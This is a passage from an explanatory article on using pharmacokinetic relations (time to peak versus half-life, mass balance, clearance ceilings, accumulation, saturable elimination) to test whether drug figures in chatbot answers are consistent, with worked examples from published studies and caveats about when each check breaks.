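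In one set of data on real drugs, the limit would flag almost no true statements. Malnoë and colleagues tabulated average peak times and half-lives for 54 oral cancer drugs, from 101 comparisons of people taking the drug with and without another medicine. Of the roughly 200 pairs of values, only one exceeds the limit, for acalabrutinib, a leukaemia drug, taken with the antibiotic rifampin. The table gives a half-life of 0.5 hours, which puts the limit at 0.72 hours, and a peak at 0.8 hours. Rounding may explain even this pair, since a peak at 0.75 hours and a half-life of 0.54 hours would round to the same values and be within the limit.

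That is a good record, but it's partly because many of these drugs have long half-lives, which make the limit easy to meet. In one comparison, vandetanib had a half-life of 209 hours and a peak at 5 hours. The limit for that half-life is about 302 hours, so an answer that put the peak at 5 *days* would also pass.

### Why extra compartments don't matter

Drugs take time to spread through the body. Many move from the blood into fat or muscle over several hours and later return, so their concentration in the blood falls steeply at first and more slowly afterwards. *Time Scale Calculus*, a paper on modelling repeated doses, nevertheless describes the Bateman function as a good approximation for many oral drugs and uses it as the starting point for its own equations. Weiss is more sceptical. In 37 healthy volunteers who had received trospium, propiverine or ketamine both by mouth and into a vein,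 Weiss compared the function with a detailed model and found that it did not adequately fit any volunteer's curve.

This would be a serious problem for the limit if the limit needed the body to be one compartment, but it doesn't. Certara's *Other special functions*, a help page for pharmacokinetic software, gives the curve for a body with three compartments:

A·e^(−a·t) + B·e^(−b·t) + C·e^(−c·t) − (A + B + C)·e^(−ka·t)

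Here A, B and C are coefficients, and a, b and c are the rates of the three phases of decline. Splitting the last term in three and pairing each piece with one of the other terms gives A × (e^(−a·t) − e^(−ka·t)) and two similar expressions, each a Bateman curve. All three curves contribute positively to the concentration in the standard model. In that model, drug enters the central compartment (the blood and the tissues that fill as fast as the blood does) and moves between it and the other compartments.

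Each of the three curves peaks within 1.44 half-lives, calculated from the slower of its two rates, and neither rate is slower than the terminal rate. After 1.44 terminal half-lives, all three curves are falling, so their sum must be falling.

The argument requires the half-life of the last and slowest phase. In the goats from the previous section, one drug had three half-lives, from 0.53 to 9.96 hours. The shortest would put the limit at 46 minutes and the longest at 14.4 hours. Researchers who stop taking blood samples too early can also end up with the wrong half-life, because they mistake an earlier, steeper phase for the last one.

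### Flip-flop kinetics

Swapping ka and k in the formula for Tmax changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator, so Tmax stays the same. The whole concentration curve can also stay the same. A drug with a ka of 0.173 per hour, a k of 1 per hour and a volume of 6.9 litres would have the same concentration as the 500 mg tablet at every moment, and the same clearance. But its elimination half-life would be 42 minutes instead of 4 hours.

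Flip-flop kinetics occurs when a drug is absorbed more slowly than it is eliminated, so that absorption sets the terminal half-life. Eke (2026) points out in *Flip-Flop Pharmacokinetics in Pregnancy and the Future of Obstetric Pharmacology* that samples taken after a tablet or an injection into muscle often aren't enough to tell whether absorption or elimination sets the half-life. According to *Development of a biorelevant dissolution method for inhalation products*, the usual way to find out is to compare the decline in drug concentration with the decline after an injection into a vein, which skips absorption.

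The limit of 1.44 half-lives holds in either case because it uses the slower of the two rates. But it applies to the *terminal* half-life, and many answers just say "half-life". Suppose a drug has a half-life of 2 hours after injection into a vein, and a slow-dissolving tablet of it peaks at 6 hours. Those numbers are compatible, and they imply a ka of about 0.063 per hour, or an absorption half-life of 10.9 hours. The terminal half-life after the tablet would also be 10.9 hours.

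The calculation by Malnoë and colleagues handles this automatically. If the peak comes later than 1.44 times the half-life entered, the calculation switches to the other branch of the Lambert function and returns an absorption rate slower than elimination. An absorption half-life of 11 hours would be odd enough to question for a plain tablet that dissolves within minutes, but that would be a judgement about the product, since the numbers would still be consistent with each other.

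Confusing the two half-lives can also lead to bad advice about stopping a drug. By a common rule of thumb, a drug is almost gone after five half-lives. For this tablet, the 2-hour half-life gives 10 hours, but slow absorption makes the time about 55 hours. Eke gives the same warning about waiting periods after long-acting injections, such as the HIV drugs cabotegravir and rilpivirine, which continue to enter the blood from the muscle for weeks or months.

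### What breaks the limit

The proof assumes that absorption is first-order and begins at time zero, which makes it fastest at the start. This is the other assumption of the Bateman function that Weiss calls unrealistic, and several kinds of medicine violate it badly.

A **lag** before absorption delays the whole curve. If a coating delays absorption by 3 hours, the latest possible peak for a drug with a 2-hour half-life moves from 2.9 to 5.9 hours. Ordinary tablets also take some time to dissolve and leave the stomach. This delay usually makes little difference, but it can matter when the half-life is very short. Aspirin itself has a half-life of about 15 to 20 minutes, as the body quickly converts it to salicylate, so without a lag its latest possible peak is under half an hour.

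**Release at a constant rate** (zero-order absorption) removes the limit. *Application of Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Drug Delivery* gives the concentration during such release as a constant times (1 − e^(−k·t)), which keeps rising until the release stops. A tablet that releases a drug steadily for 10 hours therefore produces a peak at 10 hours, even if the drug's half-life is 2 hours. The concentration then falls with that 2-hour half-life.

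**Recycling between the gut and the liver** can produce a second peak. The liver passes some drugs into the bile, which carries them back to the gut, often after a meal. The gut then absorbs them again. If the second peak is higher than the first, Tmax is the time of the second peak.

Depots, which release an injected drug slowly from muscle or from under the skin, don't necessarily break the limit. First-order release lengthens the terminal half-life as well as delaying the peak. But a depot may also take time to start releasing the drug. In *Pharmacokinetics, Pharmacodynamics, Efficacy and Drug Resistance Selection of Injectable Long‐Acting Lenacapavir*, a study of an injected drug that prevents HIV infection, the researchers needed a chain of intermediate stages to reproduce the lag. Lenacapavir also comes as a tablet, and its absorption from the injection is slower than its elimination.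 Comparing the injection's time to peak with the tablet's half-life could therefore flag a correct claim as impossible.

**Metabolites**, the substances the body converts a drug into, have a later limit because forming them takes an extra step. If that step is also first-order, the limit doubles to 2.9 terminal half-lives. The peak is again latest when all the rates are equal. The curve is then proportional to t² × e^(−s·t), which peaks at 2/s.

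When a patient takes repeated doses, counting the time to peak from the first dose makes the check unreliable. Counting from the latest dose of a regular schedule is safe because the peak then comes earlier than after a single dose. For the drug with a 6-hour half-life and a ka of 1.0 per hour, Malnoë and colleagues' formula for repeated doses gives a peak 1.7 hours after each dose if the patient takes it every 6 hours, compared with 2.4 hours after a single dose.

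The word "peak" can also refer to a drug's effect. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, reaches its highest concentration within hours, but its full effect on clotting takes three or four days. Its half-life is about 40 hours, so a program that interpreted "peaks after three days" as referring to concentration would compare 72 hours with a limit of 58 and flag the claim.

### A true statement that fails the check

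Concerta is an extended-release form of methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its label, published by the US drug regulator, the FDA, reports measurements from 36 healthy adults who took one 18 mg tablet. On average, the drug's concentration peaked at 6.8 hours and its half-life was 3.5 hours. For that half-life, the check allows a peak no later than 5.0 hours, so a chatbot that repeated the label's figures correctly would fail.

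Averaging can't explain the conflict. If each person's peak came within 1.44 of their own half-lives, the average peak time would be at most 1.44 times the average half-life. Chance is also a poor explanation. Peak times varied among the 36 adults with a standard deviation of 1.8 hours, but their average is uncertain by only about 0.3 hours.

This happens because the tablet releases the drug in two stages. About 22% is available immediately. The tablet then takes in water, which makes a layer inside it swell and push the remaining 78% out through a small hole over several hours. According to the label, the concentration reaches a first maximum after about an hour, then rises gradually for another 5 to 9 hours before falling.

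Slow first-order release alone would not have broken the limit, because it would also have lengthened the terminal half-life. The tablet's half-life is instead close to the 3.0 hours that the label gives for ordinary methylphenidate tablets, which suggests that the tablet had released most of its drug by the time the researchers measured the decline.

The figures for the ordinary tablets also fail, but for a different reason. The volunteers took three 5 mg doses, 4 hours apart, and the average time to peak was 6.5 hours, above the limit of 4.3 hours. That time was measured from the first dose, but the highest concentration presumably followed the second dose in some people and the third in others.

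It is better to leave the check unresolved for any extended-release product than to raise the limit to avoid these false alarms. Across all doses, Concerta's label puts the average peak between 6 and 10 hours, which is up to 2.9 half-lives. A limit that allowed this would be twice the correct one for ordinary tablets, and would almost let through the 6-hour peak with a 2-hour half-life. Letters such as ER, XR, XL or SR after the name often identify an extended-release product, but "Concerta" has none, so the reader has to look at the package or leaflet.

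### Why ka is hard to pin down

Another weakness of the three-number check is that the stated ka may be a poor estimate, even if it comes from a good study. Researchers who have only a half-life and a peak time have to calculate ka from them, which magnifies small errors.

For the drug with a 6-hour half-life and a peak at 2.4 hours, moving the peak 10% earlier raises the calculated ka from 1.0 to about 1.17 per hour, and moving it 10% later lowers ka to about 0.87. The error is larger when absorption is slow. For the slow-dissolving tablet with a 2-hour elimination half-life, a peak at 6 hours implied an absorption half-life of 10.9 hours. A peak at 5.4 hours would imply 8.3 hours, and one at 6.6 hours would imply 14.3. Blood samples taken an hour apart could easily miss the true peak by that much.

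Malnoë and colleagues found 54 cases in which another medicine seemed to change the average absorption time (1/ka) by more than 30%. They then moved the peak times by 10% in either direction to test how much this affected their results, and only 33 of the 54 cases still met that threshold.

Better sampling helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling*, Tewari and Kimko (2026) had AI systems estimate five pharmacokinetic quantities from simulated injections under the skin, with hourly concentrations over two weeks. Their multi-agent system recovered all five to within 5% for 78 of the first 100 profiles. Tewari and Kimko attribute the other 22 to slow absorption, which makes ka and the volume hard to determine separately. On the 20 hardest profiles, a simpler system using the same Claude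 model had a median error of 45% for both ka and the central volume, but only 0.2% for clearance. The swapped version of the 500 mg tablet shows how this can happen, because its ka and volume are very different from the original's but its clearance is the same.

The multi-agent system had a median ka error of only 0.2% on those 20 profiles, so a more careful search could often recover ka from the data. This is easier with simulated data because the fitted model has the right form. With data from real volunteers, Weiss found that fitting the Bateman function to oral measurements alone underestimated the average absorption time by up to 70%. An error of 70% would make the estimated ka more than three times the true value.

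### How much tolerance to allow

The check should calculate the time to peak from ka and the half-life, because working back to ka magnifies errors. The calculated peak time is not very sensitive to errors in ka. With a 6-hour half-life, doubling ka from 1.0 to 2.0 per hour moves the peak from 2.4 to 1.5 hours, and halving it to 0.5 moves the peak to 3.8 hours. Even if the true ka were 0.3, an error about as large as the worst that Weiss found, the peak would be at 5.2 hours. The stated peak at 8 hours is later than all of these, so it fails the check.

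The check is circular when one of the three numbers was calculated from the other two with the same formula. The lenacapavir researchers, for example, calculated ka for the tablets from the peak time and the elimination rate. An answer that copied all three numbers from their work would pass even if the peak time were wrong.

The two-number limit first has to allow for rounding. "About 6 hours" might mean 5.5, and "2 hours" might mean 2.5, which would raise the limit to 3.6 hours. The answer still fails, because 5.5 is above 3.6. If both numbers are the same kind of average from the same people, as on the Concerta label, the limit needs no further allowance for differences between people.

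However, chatbots rarely show where their numbers come from, and may take the peak from one study and the half-life from another. Even one set of measurements can yield very different half-lives. *PK-DB* (Grzegorzewski, Brandhorst and colleagues, 2020) describes a database that recalculates such values from published concentration curves. One example uses a study of people who took codeine, which the body partly converts to morphine. For one group, the study reported an average morphine half-life of 9.4 hours, but recalculating it from the group's average curve gave 4.15 hours. Across three groups, the recalculated values were 32% to 59% lower than the reported ones.

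Those gaps are probably larger than usual, because morphine was a metabolite here and people differed so much that the standard deviation of the half-life in that group, 11.7 hours, was larger than the average. Still, the gaps are a reason not to call a narrow violation impossible. A reviewer can check how much longer the half-life would have to be to remove the violation. If 20% would be enough, a difference between studies could explain it, and the result is "unresolved". The tablet with the 6-hour peak would need a half-life of 4.2 hours instead of 2, which is much harder to explain by a difference between studies, though the codeine study shows that such discrepancies do occur.

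### Questions to ask before calling a claim impossible

1. **Does "peak" mean the highest concentration in the blood?** The limit says nothing about when a drug works best.
2. **When does the clock start?** It should start at a single dose, or at the latest dose of a regular schedule.
3. **Is it the terminal half-life, for the same product and route?** A half-life measured after an injection, or with another type of tablet, may not apply.
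4. **Does the product start releasing its drug at once, without holding some back?** For extended-release products the check is unresolved. For a coated tablet with a known delay, subtract the delay from the peak time first.
5. **Do the numbers describe the drug itself?** For a metabolite formed in one step, use 2.9 half-lives instead of 1.44.
6. **Does the drug return to the gut in bile?** Patient leaflets seldom mention this, but a pharmacist can look it up.
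7. **Do the numbers still conflict after allowing for rounding and different sources?** Dividing the peak time by 1.44 gives the shortest half-life that would fit.

A reader can settle most of these questions from the invented answer, but not whether the drug returns to the gut in bile or whether the two numbers come from the same study. A reader who asks a pharmacist about the conflict should therefore ask about both, as well as which number is wrong.

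## Checking dose, concentration, clearance and steady state

The limit on the time of the peak compares two times. An answer that also gives a dose, concentration, volume or clearance can fail more checks, because most relations between these quantities follow from mass balance. The amount of drug in the body at any moment must equal the amount that has entered minus the amount that has been eliminated.

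### Volume, clearance and half-life

One equation links three numbers that often appear together in descriptions of a drug:

t½ = 0.693 × V / CL

The amount of drug in the body is the concentration times V, and the body removes drug at a rate equal to the concentration times CL. Dividing the rate by the amount gives k = CL/V, and the half-life is 0.693/k.

Suppose an answer gives a drug a volume of distribution of 40 litres, a clearance of 5 litres per hour and a half-life of 24 hours. The half-life equation gives 0.693 × 40 ÷ 5 = 5.5 hours, so the three values cannot all be right. A half-life of 24 hours would require a volume of 173 litres or a clearance of 1.2 litres per hour.

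The equation is exact if the body behaves as one compartment. If the drug moves slowly between blood and tissues, it matters which volume the answer gives. Research articles often report the volume at steady state, when drug enters and leaves the tissues equally fast. Open Education Alberta's *Apparent volume of distribution* explains why the volume in the terminal phase is typically a little larger. Drug returning from the tissues lags behind the falling plasma concentration, so the tissues hold more drug relative to the plasma than they do at steady state.

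In *Simplifying Pharmacokinetics, Applying it to Drug and Dosage Form Development*, Benet and Sodhi (2025) use an invented drug, KL25A, with a steady-state volume of 142 litres and a clearance of 26.9 litres per hour. The half-life equation gives 3.7 hours, but the terminal half-life on the drug's concentration curve is 4.0 hours.

If the equation uses the steady-state volume, the terminal half-life can be longer than it predicts, but not shorter. Steady-state volume divided by clearance is the average time the drug spends in the body after an injection into a vein. That average can't exceed 1.44 terminal half-lives, because all the other phases are faster.

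The terminal half-life can be much longer than the value calculated from clearance and volume. Bone takes up the osteoporosis drug alendronate and releases it so slowly that its terminal half-life is more than ten years, although the half-life calculated from its clearance and its volume outside bone would be a few hours. So if the 40 litres is a steady-state volume, a half-life of 3 hours would be impossible, but one of 24 hours is only suspicious.

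Studies that give a drug only by mouth usually can't measure volume (V) or clearance (CL), only the "apparent" values V/F and CL/F. F cancels out of the half-life calculation when both values are apparent, but combining a true volume with an apparent clearance makes the calculated half-life too short.

### Dose, exposure and concentration

Adding up the drug that the body removes at each moment gives CL × AUC, which must equal the amount that reached the circulation:

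AUC = F × dose / CL

For the 500 mg tablet, this gives an AUC of 400 mg ÷ 6.9 litres per hour = 58 mg·h per litre. If an answer gave the same dose, bioavailability and clearance but an AUC of 580, at least one of the four numbers must be wrong.

Mass balance also exposes a slip in the tutorial by Benet and Sodhi. They give the injected dose of KL25A as 250 mg in the text but 2.5 g in a table. In the same table, the subject excreted 1.43 g of unchanged drug in the urine. Nobody can excrete 1,430 mg of a drug after receiving 250 mg, so the text must be wrong if the urine figure is right. Their AUC and clearance multiply to 2,500 mg, but that is weaker evidence because they calculated the clearance from the dose.

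After a single dose has mixed with the blood, the plasma can't hold more drug than the person received. A 70 kg adult has about 3 litres of plasma, so a 500 mg dose can't produce a concentration above about 167 mg per litre. This limit is lenient because most drugs spread well beyond the plasma. Dividing the dose by the volume of distribution, V, gives a stricter limit, but it holds only if the drug spreads through the body immediately. For KL25A, 2,500 mg ÷ 142 litres is 18 mg per litre, but the concentration curve starts at 31 mg per litre because the drug has not yet reached the tissues.

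Neither limit applies to blood taken near the injection site before the drug has mixed into the rest of the blood, or to someone who still has drug in the body from earlier doses. Substances that the body also makes or gets from food, such as potassium, need a separate allowance for the amount already in the body.

The same reasoning sets a minimum for V, because the body must contain at least the drug in its plasma. Pharmacology2000's teaching page *Pharmacokinetics* gives 0.04 to 0.1 litres per kg for drugs that stay in the plasma, such as heparin. A volume of 0.5 litres for a 70 kg adult is therefore impossible.

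Volume of distribution has no matching maximum. A 70 kg man contains about 42 litres of water, but *Pharmacokinetics of quinine, chloroquine and amodiaquine. Clinical implications* gives the malaria drug chloroquine a volume of more than 100 litres per kg, or over 7,000 litres for that man. With the reported half-life of one to two months, that volume implies an unremarkable clearance of about 3 to 7 litres per hour.

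### Can more than 100% of a dose reach the blood?

True bioavailability is a fraction of the dose, so it lies between 0 and 1. But researchers usually estimate it by dividing the AUC after a tablet by the AUC after an injection into a vein, adjusted for dose, and this ratio can exceed 1.

Wakuda, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *An Explanation of Why Dose-Corrected Area Under the Curve for Alternate Administration*, collected 34 published ratios above 1.02, 16 of them from studies in humans. Researchers have usually blamed experimental error. In one study of a synthetic hormone, for example, the ratio was 66% too high, and up to 40% of the drug for injection into a vein stuck to the syringe. If only 60% of the drug entered the vein, the ratio would be too high by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, which would explain the whole excess, although Wakuda and colleagues consider the loss only a partial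 explanation.

Wakuda and colleagues propose that slow absorption can itself increase the AUC. Their best evidence comes from nine people who took the stomach drug cimetidine. The participants' kidneys seemed to clear 21.6 litres per hour after oral doses and 35.6 after injections. Other researchers have disputed the theory. By the usual definition, the amount of drug removed equals clearance × AUC however slowly the drug is absorbed, so a larger AUC from the same amount of drug requires a lower clearance. Neither side claims that more drug enters the blood than the patient took.

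Two other explanations are less controversial. *Animal versus human oral drug bioavailability* points out that drug returning to the gut in bile can be counted again when the gut reabsorbs it, which can push the apparent fraction absorbed above 1. Also, *relative* bioavailability compares two products, so it can exceed 100%. In measurements that Benet and Sodhi reproduce, an extended-release tablet of the cholesterol drug lovastatin gave an average AUC 71% higher than an ordinary tablet after four weeks.

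A reviewer should therefore flag "130% of the dose enters your bloodstream" but treat "measured bioavailability was 105%" as unresolved.

### How much the organs can clear

An organ can't clear more blood than flows through it. These are the flows that Benet and Sodhi use for an adult:

| Route | Flow, litres per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Liver | 90 |
| Kidneys | 70 |
| Filtration by the kidneys | 7 |
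| Whole circulation (cardiac output) | 270 |

For any drug, the clearances of the separate organs add up to the total clearance, so an answer that gives a total of 10 litres per hour and a kidney clearance of 15 contradicts itself.

The kidneys can clear a drug faster than they filter it, because kidney cells can also pump drug into the urine. They clear metformin, one of the world's most common diabetes drugs, at about 36 litres per hour, which is five times the filtration rate but only half the blood flow to the kidneys. A program that used the filtration rate as the upper limit would flag a correct statement of metformin's clearance.

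Blood flow also limits bioavailability, because a swallowed drug has to pass through the liver before it reaches the general circulation. Toutain and Bousquet-Mélou (2004), in *Plasma clearance*, give the maximum bioavailability as 1 minus the liver's clearance divided by its blood flow. If the liver clears a drug at 60 litres per hour, at most a third of a swallowed dose can reach the circulation, so a stated bioavailability of 90% is impossible. In dogs, the gut absorbs all of an oral dose of the heart drug propranolol, but the liver clears it about as fast as blood arrives, so only 16% reaches the circulation.

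These ceilings apply to *blood* clearance, but most studies measure the drug's concentration in plasma and report *plasma* clearance. Blood clearance equals plasma clearance divided by the ratio of the blood concentration to the plasma concentration. If a drug collects in red blood cells and its blood concentration is twice its plasma concentration, a liver plasma clearance of 120 litres per hour, which is above the ceiling, corresponds to a blood clearance of only 60 litres per hour, which is below it. If the drug stays out of red cells, which make up about 40% of blood, the blood clearance is about 1.7 times the plasma clearance, so it can exceed the ceiling even when the plasma clearance doesn't.

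Mixing blood and plasma values can also hide a discrepancy. KL25A's 142-litre volume is a blood value and belongs with its blood clearance of 26.9 litres per hour. Using the plasma clearance of 24.2 litres per hour instead gives a half-life of 4.1 hours, which happens to be closer to the true terminal half-life than the result from the matched pair.

Even total blood clearance can exceed cardiac output if the drug breaks down in the blood. Enzymes in red blood cells break down esmolol, an injected drug that slows the heart, and its clearance in a 70 kg adult is about 1,400 litres per hour. When a researcher on the mailing list PharmPK (2003) asked about a clearance ten times the liver's blood flow, another member suggested that the drug might be breaking down in the blood or binding to red cells.

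The lungs are another exception. Drug injected into a vein passes through them before it reaches the arteries, and if they remove more than half of it, the calculated clearance can be higher than cardiac output. Apparent clearance after oral doses can also exceed these ceilings, because it is clearance divided by F, which can be small.

Toutain and Bousquet-Mélou classify a clearance as high if it is about 35% of cardiac output and low if it is about 5%, so the high value must be seven times the low one in every species. Their table follows this ratio for rats, cats and dogs, but the human values are 28 and 5.8 mL per minute per kg, a ratio of 4.8. With a high value of 28, the low one should be 4.0.

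### Repeated doses

With regular doses, the concentration rises until the body removes as much drug between doses as each dose supplies. At this steady state, the average concentration is F × dose ÷ (CL × interval). For the 500 mg tablet taken every 8 hours, that is 400 ÷ (6.9 × 8), or 7.2 mg per litre.

The gap between a drug's current level and its steady-state level halves with every half-life, so after n half-lives the drug has reached a fraction 1 − 2^(−n) of its steady-state level.

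| Half-lives since starting | Share of steady state reached |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 5 | 97% |

After the last dose, the same percentages describe how far the concentration has fallen. Doubling every dose doubles the final level but doesn't make the drug reach it sooner. A larger first dose, called a loading dose, does make the drug reach it sooner, and doctors use one when they can't wait. A claim that the drug reaches a steady level on the first day can therefore be correct if the answer mentions a loading dose.

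Accumulation is how much higher the level becomes than after one dose. A fraction q = 2^(−interval/half-life) of each dose remains when the next is due. Just after a dose, the body contains that dose, q of the previous one, q² of the one before, and so on. The sum 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1 − q), so:

accumulation = 1 / (1 − 2^(−interval/half-life))

At steady state, a once-daily drug with a 24-hour half-life reaches twice its level after the first dose. With a 4-hour half-life the increase is under 2%, and with a 7-day half-life the level rises to 10.6 times the first-dose level. An answer that gives a once-daily drug a half-life of a week and says it "doesn't build up" therefore fails this check.

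The formula assumes that the drug is absorbed quickly and that the half-life is for the right product. After four weeks of once-daily ordinary lovastatin tablets, the peak level of lovastatin acid, the drug's active form, was the same as on the first day. With extended-release tablets, it was 1.88 times as high as on the first day, which would suggest a half-life of about 22 hours. Slow absorption probably explains most of the difference, so using the ordinary tablet's half-life would make a true claim about the extended-release tablet look wrong.

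### "Fully working in five days, out of your system in one"

Suppose a chatbot tells someone starting an antidepressant: "Sertraline has a half-life of about 26 hours. It will be fully working after five days, and when you stop, it will be out of your system in a day."

With a half-life of 26 hours, five days is 120 ÷ 26 = 4.6 half-lives, by which time the concentration has reached 96% of its steady state. Five days is therefore right for the blood level, but "fully working" describes the effect, and antidepressants usually take several weeks to relieve depression. The half-life doesn't measure that delay, and a reader who used it to confirm the claim might give up on the medicine too early.

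The other half of the sentence contradicts the stated half-life. One day is 0.92 half-lives, so 53% of the drug would remain. By the usual rule of four or five half-lives, sertraline takes between 4 and 5.5 days to leave the body.

The effect can also outlast the drug. Omeprazole has a half-life of about an hour, but it permanently disables the pumps that release acid into the stomach, and acid production recovers over days as the body makes new pumps. Advice that a dose will be gone from your blood by tonight but still working tomorrow can therefore be correct.

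The terminal half-life can mislead even about the amount of drug in the body. In a companion paper, Toutain stresses that it is not the time the body takes to eliminate half the dose. For example, about half of an injected dose of alendronate leaves in the urine within three days, although the drug's terminal half-life is more than ten years.

### When a drug has no fixed half-life

All the half-life calculations so far assume that the body removes a constant fraction of the drug per hour. But enzymes can only work so fast. When they approach their limit, the rate of removal follows a different equation:

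rate = Vmax × C / (Km + C)

Vmax is the maximum removal rate, C is the concentration, and Km is the concentration at which the removal rate is half of Vmax. Clearance is the removal rate divided by C, or Vmax/(Km + C), so it falls as the concentration rises. At low concentrations it is nearly constant, so the usual checks work.

Phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, reaches the limit at ordinary doses. At steady state the daily dose equals the daily removal, so C = Km × dose / (Vmax − dose). The following figures use a Vmax of 500 mg per day and a Km of 5 mg per litre, both realistic for an adult, and assume all of the drug reaches the blood.

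| Daily dose | Steady concentration |
| --- | --- |
| 300 mg | 7.5 mg per litre |
| 400 mg | 20 mg per litre |
| 450 mg | 45 mg per litre |
| 500 mg | None: the level keeps rising |

Doctors usually aim for a blood phenytoin level of 10 to 20 mg per litre. If a chatbot told someone taking 300 mg a day that increasing the dose by a third would raise the level by a third, the claim would pass a check that assumes constant clearance. But the level would actually rise to 2.7 times what it was, and adding another 50 mg to the higher dose would make it toxic.

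Alcohol is an even simpler case, because after a few drinks the body removes it at an almost constant rate. If the blood level falls by 0.15 g per litre every hour, it takes five hours to go from 1.5 to 0.75 g per litre and two and a half to go from 0.75 to 0.375. Multiplying the first "half-life" by five would give a wait of 25 hours, when about 10 would be enough.

For such drugs, checks that use a fixed half-life or clearance should return "unresolved". Mass balance still holds, so a program can keep testing whether more drug came out than went in. The words "non-linear" or "saturable" in the prescribing information identify many of these drugs.

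### The checks at work on published studies

Doctors and chatbots both get their numbers from studies, and studies contain mistakes too. PK-DB, the database that recalculates pharmacokinetic values from published curves, held data from 512 studies in 2020. When someone uploads a study, its validation rules reject missing fields and concentrations in units that don't convert to mass or moles per litre. Curators then compare the study with others of the same drug.

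The validation rules can't catch a value given in micrograms per litre that should be in milligrams per litre, because both are units of concentration. Comparing the value with dozens of other studies, however, shows that it is a thousand times too low. When Grzegorzewski and colleagues pooled 44 studies of caffeine, they traced most of the visible outliers to mistakes in their own data entry or in the publications. Wang and colleagues had reported incorrect units, and Seng and colleagues had miscalculated volumes per kg of body weight. The codeine study from the previous section also had its concentration curves and peaks in the wrong units.

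The curators couldn't tell whether some outliers were errors or real values from unusual people. In one caffeine study, a participant had a suspiciously long half-life, and in another, eleven people had very high clearances.

Agreement between publications can also be misleading. *Pharmacokinetics of Caffeine* (Grzegorzewski, Bartsch and colleagues, 2022) excluded four papers that showed the same bias as outliers from its analysis of 141 publications. The four papers probably came from a single trial, so a chatbot that cited them as independent support for a number could be counting one experiment four times.

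### Why exact relations fail for averages

The two morphine half-lives from the codeine study, 9.4 hours as reported and 4.15 hours as recalculated, could both be correct. Ideally, researchers calculate each person's half-life and then average the results, but PK-DB had only the average concentration curve. People with high concentrations affect that curve the most. An average of individual half-lives counts everyone equally, so a few people with very long half-lives can raise it a lot.

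The recalculated area under the curve (AUC) was within 6% of the reported one up to the last blood sample, but the gap grew to 25% when both were extended to infinity. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the unmeasured part of the curve after the last sample.

Grzegorzewski and colleagues call the recalculated values a good match because they all lie within the reported standard deviations. That test is weak here because, with an average half-life of 9.4 hours and a standard deviation of 11.7 hours, any half-life from zero to 21 hours would pass.

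The same problem affects the equation for half-life. If two people both have a volume of 40 litres, but one has a clearance of 2 litres per hour and the other 10, their half-lives are 13.9 and 2.8 hours, which average 8.3. Their average clearance is 6 litres per hour, for which the equation gives a half-life of 4.6 hours. A table that reported 40 litres, 6 litres per hour and 8.3 hours would fail the check although every number in it was correct.

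Relations that involve only addition still hold for averages, but those that involve ratios or products generally don't. If kidney clearance is below total clearance in every person, average kidney clearance must be below average total clearance. Half-life, however, is calculated by dividing by clearance, so when clearance varies from person to person, the average half-life tends to be longer than the half-life calculated from the average volume and clearance.

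Real data show this pattern. *Evaluation of Piperacillin/Sulbactam, Piperacillin/Tazobactam and Cefoperazone/Sulbactam Dosages in Gram-Negative Bacterial Bloodstream Infections* lists average volumes, clearances and half-lives of three antibiotic ingredients in 13 groups of people with different kidney function. In 12 of the groups, the reported half-life is between 1% shorter and 24% longer than the equation gives from the volume and clearance. In the remaining group, the reported half-life of sulbactam is 4.1 hours, 45% longer than the 2.8 hours the equation gives.

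Sulbactam clearance varied widely in that group, with an average of 7.0 litres per hour and a standard deviation of 4.2. If clearance has a lognormal distribution (a common skewed pattern) and varies independently of volume, the average half-life is the equation's prediction multiplied by 1 + (standard deviation ÷ average)². Here that factor is 1.36, which raises the predicted half-life from 2.8 hours to 3.8 and removes most of the gap.

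By this rough guide, a gap of up to about 50% between averages should count as unresolved. For the drug with the stated half-life of 24 hours, the equation gave 5.5 hours. Averaging alone could explain that gap only if the standard deviation of clearance were 1.8 times its average.

The antibiotic table does contain an impossible number, but this equation can't detect it. The table gives the half-life of piperacillin in eight people as 0.95 hours with a standard deviation of 5.6. If a quantity can't be negative, its standard deviation is at most the average times the square root of the number of people, which happens when one person has the entire total and everyone else has zero. The limit here is 0.95 × √8 = 2.7 hours. The standard deviation is above the limit in all five piperacillin groups. Someone probably converted the averages from minutes to hours but forgot to convert the standard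 deviations, since 57 minutes with a standard deviation of 5.6 minutes would be reasonable.

### Numbers from different groups of people

A chatbot can also combine correct numbers into an impossible set. The antibiotic table lists sulbactam with a volume of 30.5 litres and a half-life of 0.7 hours in people with good kidney function, and a clearance of 2.68 litres per hour in people whose kidneys have almost stopped working. An answer that combined these three numbers would fail the check, because that volume and clearance give a half-life of 7.9 hours, 11 times the stated one. Each number would match its source, so a reader who looked them up would miss the problem unless they noticed that the clearance came from different patients.

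Researchers who combine published models have to watch for this too. In *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space*, Fauvel, Pavone and colleagues (2026) generated virtual patients by combining a published model of how the Parkinson's drug levodopa moves through the body with another of how it affects symptoms. They discarded patients who couldn't reach their target concentration with a high single dose, and those who would exceed it even with a low one. In a separate test, they made the virtual patients much more sensitive to the drug and their untreated symptoms milder, and none were treatable by the same rule. Each value could look reasonable on its own and still be useless with the others, though this doesn't prove that the combinations are impossible, since real patients can also be very hard to treat.

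## Checking laboratory values, test accuracy and risk figures

People also ask chatbots what a blood test result means, how far to trust a positive test and how much a treatment would help. The numbers in those answers have their own invariants, some of which hospital laboratories already use to check results.

### Blood gases

A blood gas test shows how acidic the blood is and how much carbon dioxide it contains. Carbon dioxide forms an acid in water and bicarbonate neutralises acid, so the pH depends on the ratio between them. This is the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation:

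pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide))

Bicarbonate is in mmol/L and carbon dioxide is a pressure in mmHg, which the factor 0.03 converts to a dissolved amount. For typical healthy values of 24 and 40:

- 0.03 × 40 = 1.2
- 24 ÷ 1.2 = 20
- log₁₀(20) = 1.30
- pH = 6.1 + 1.30 = 7.40

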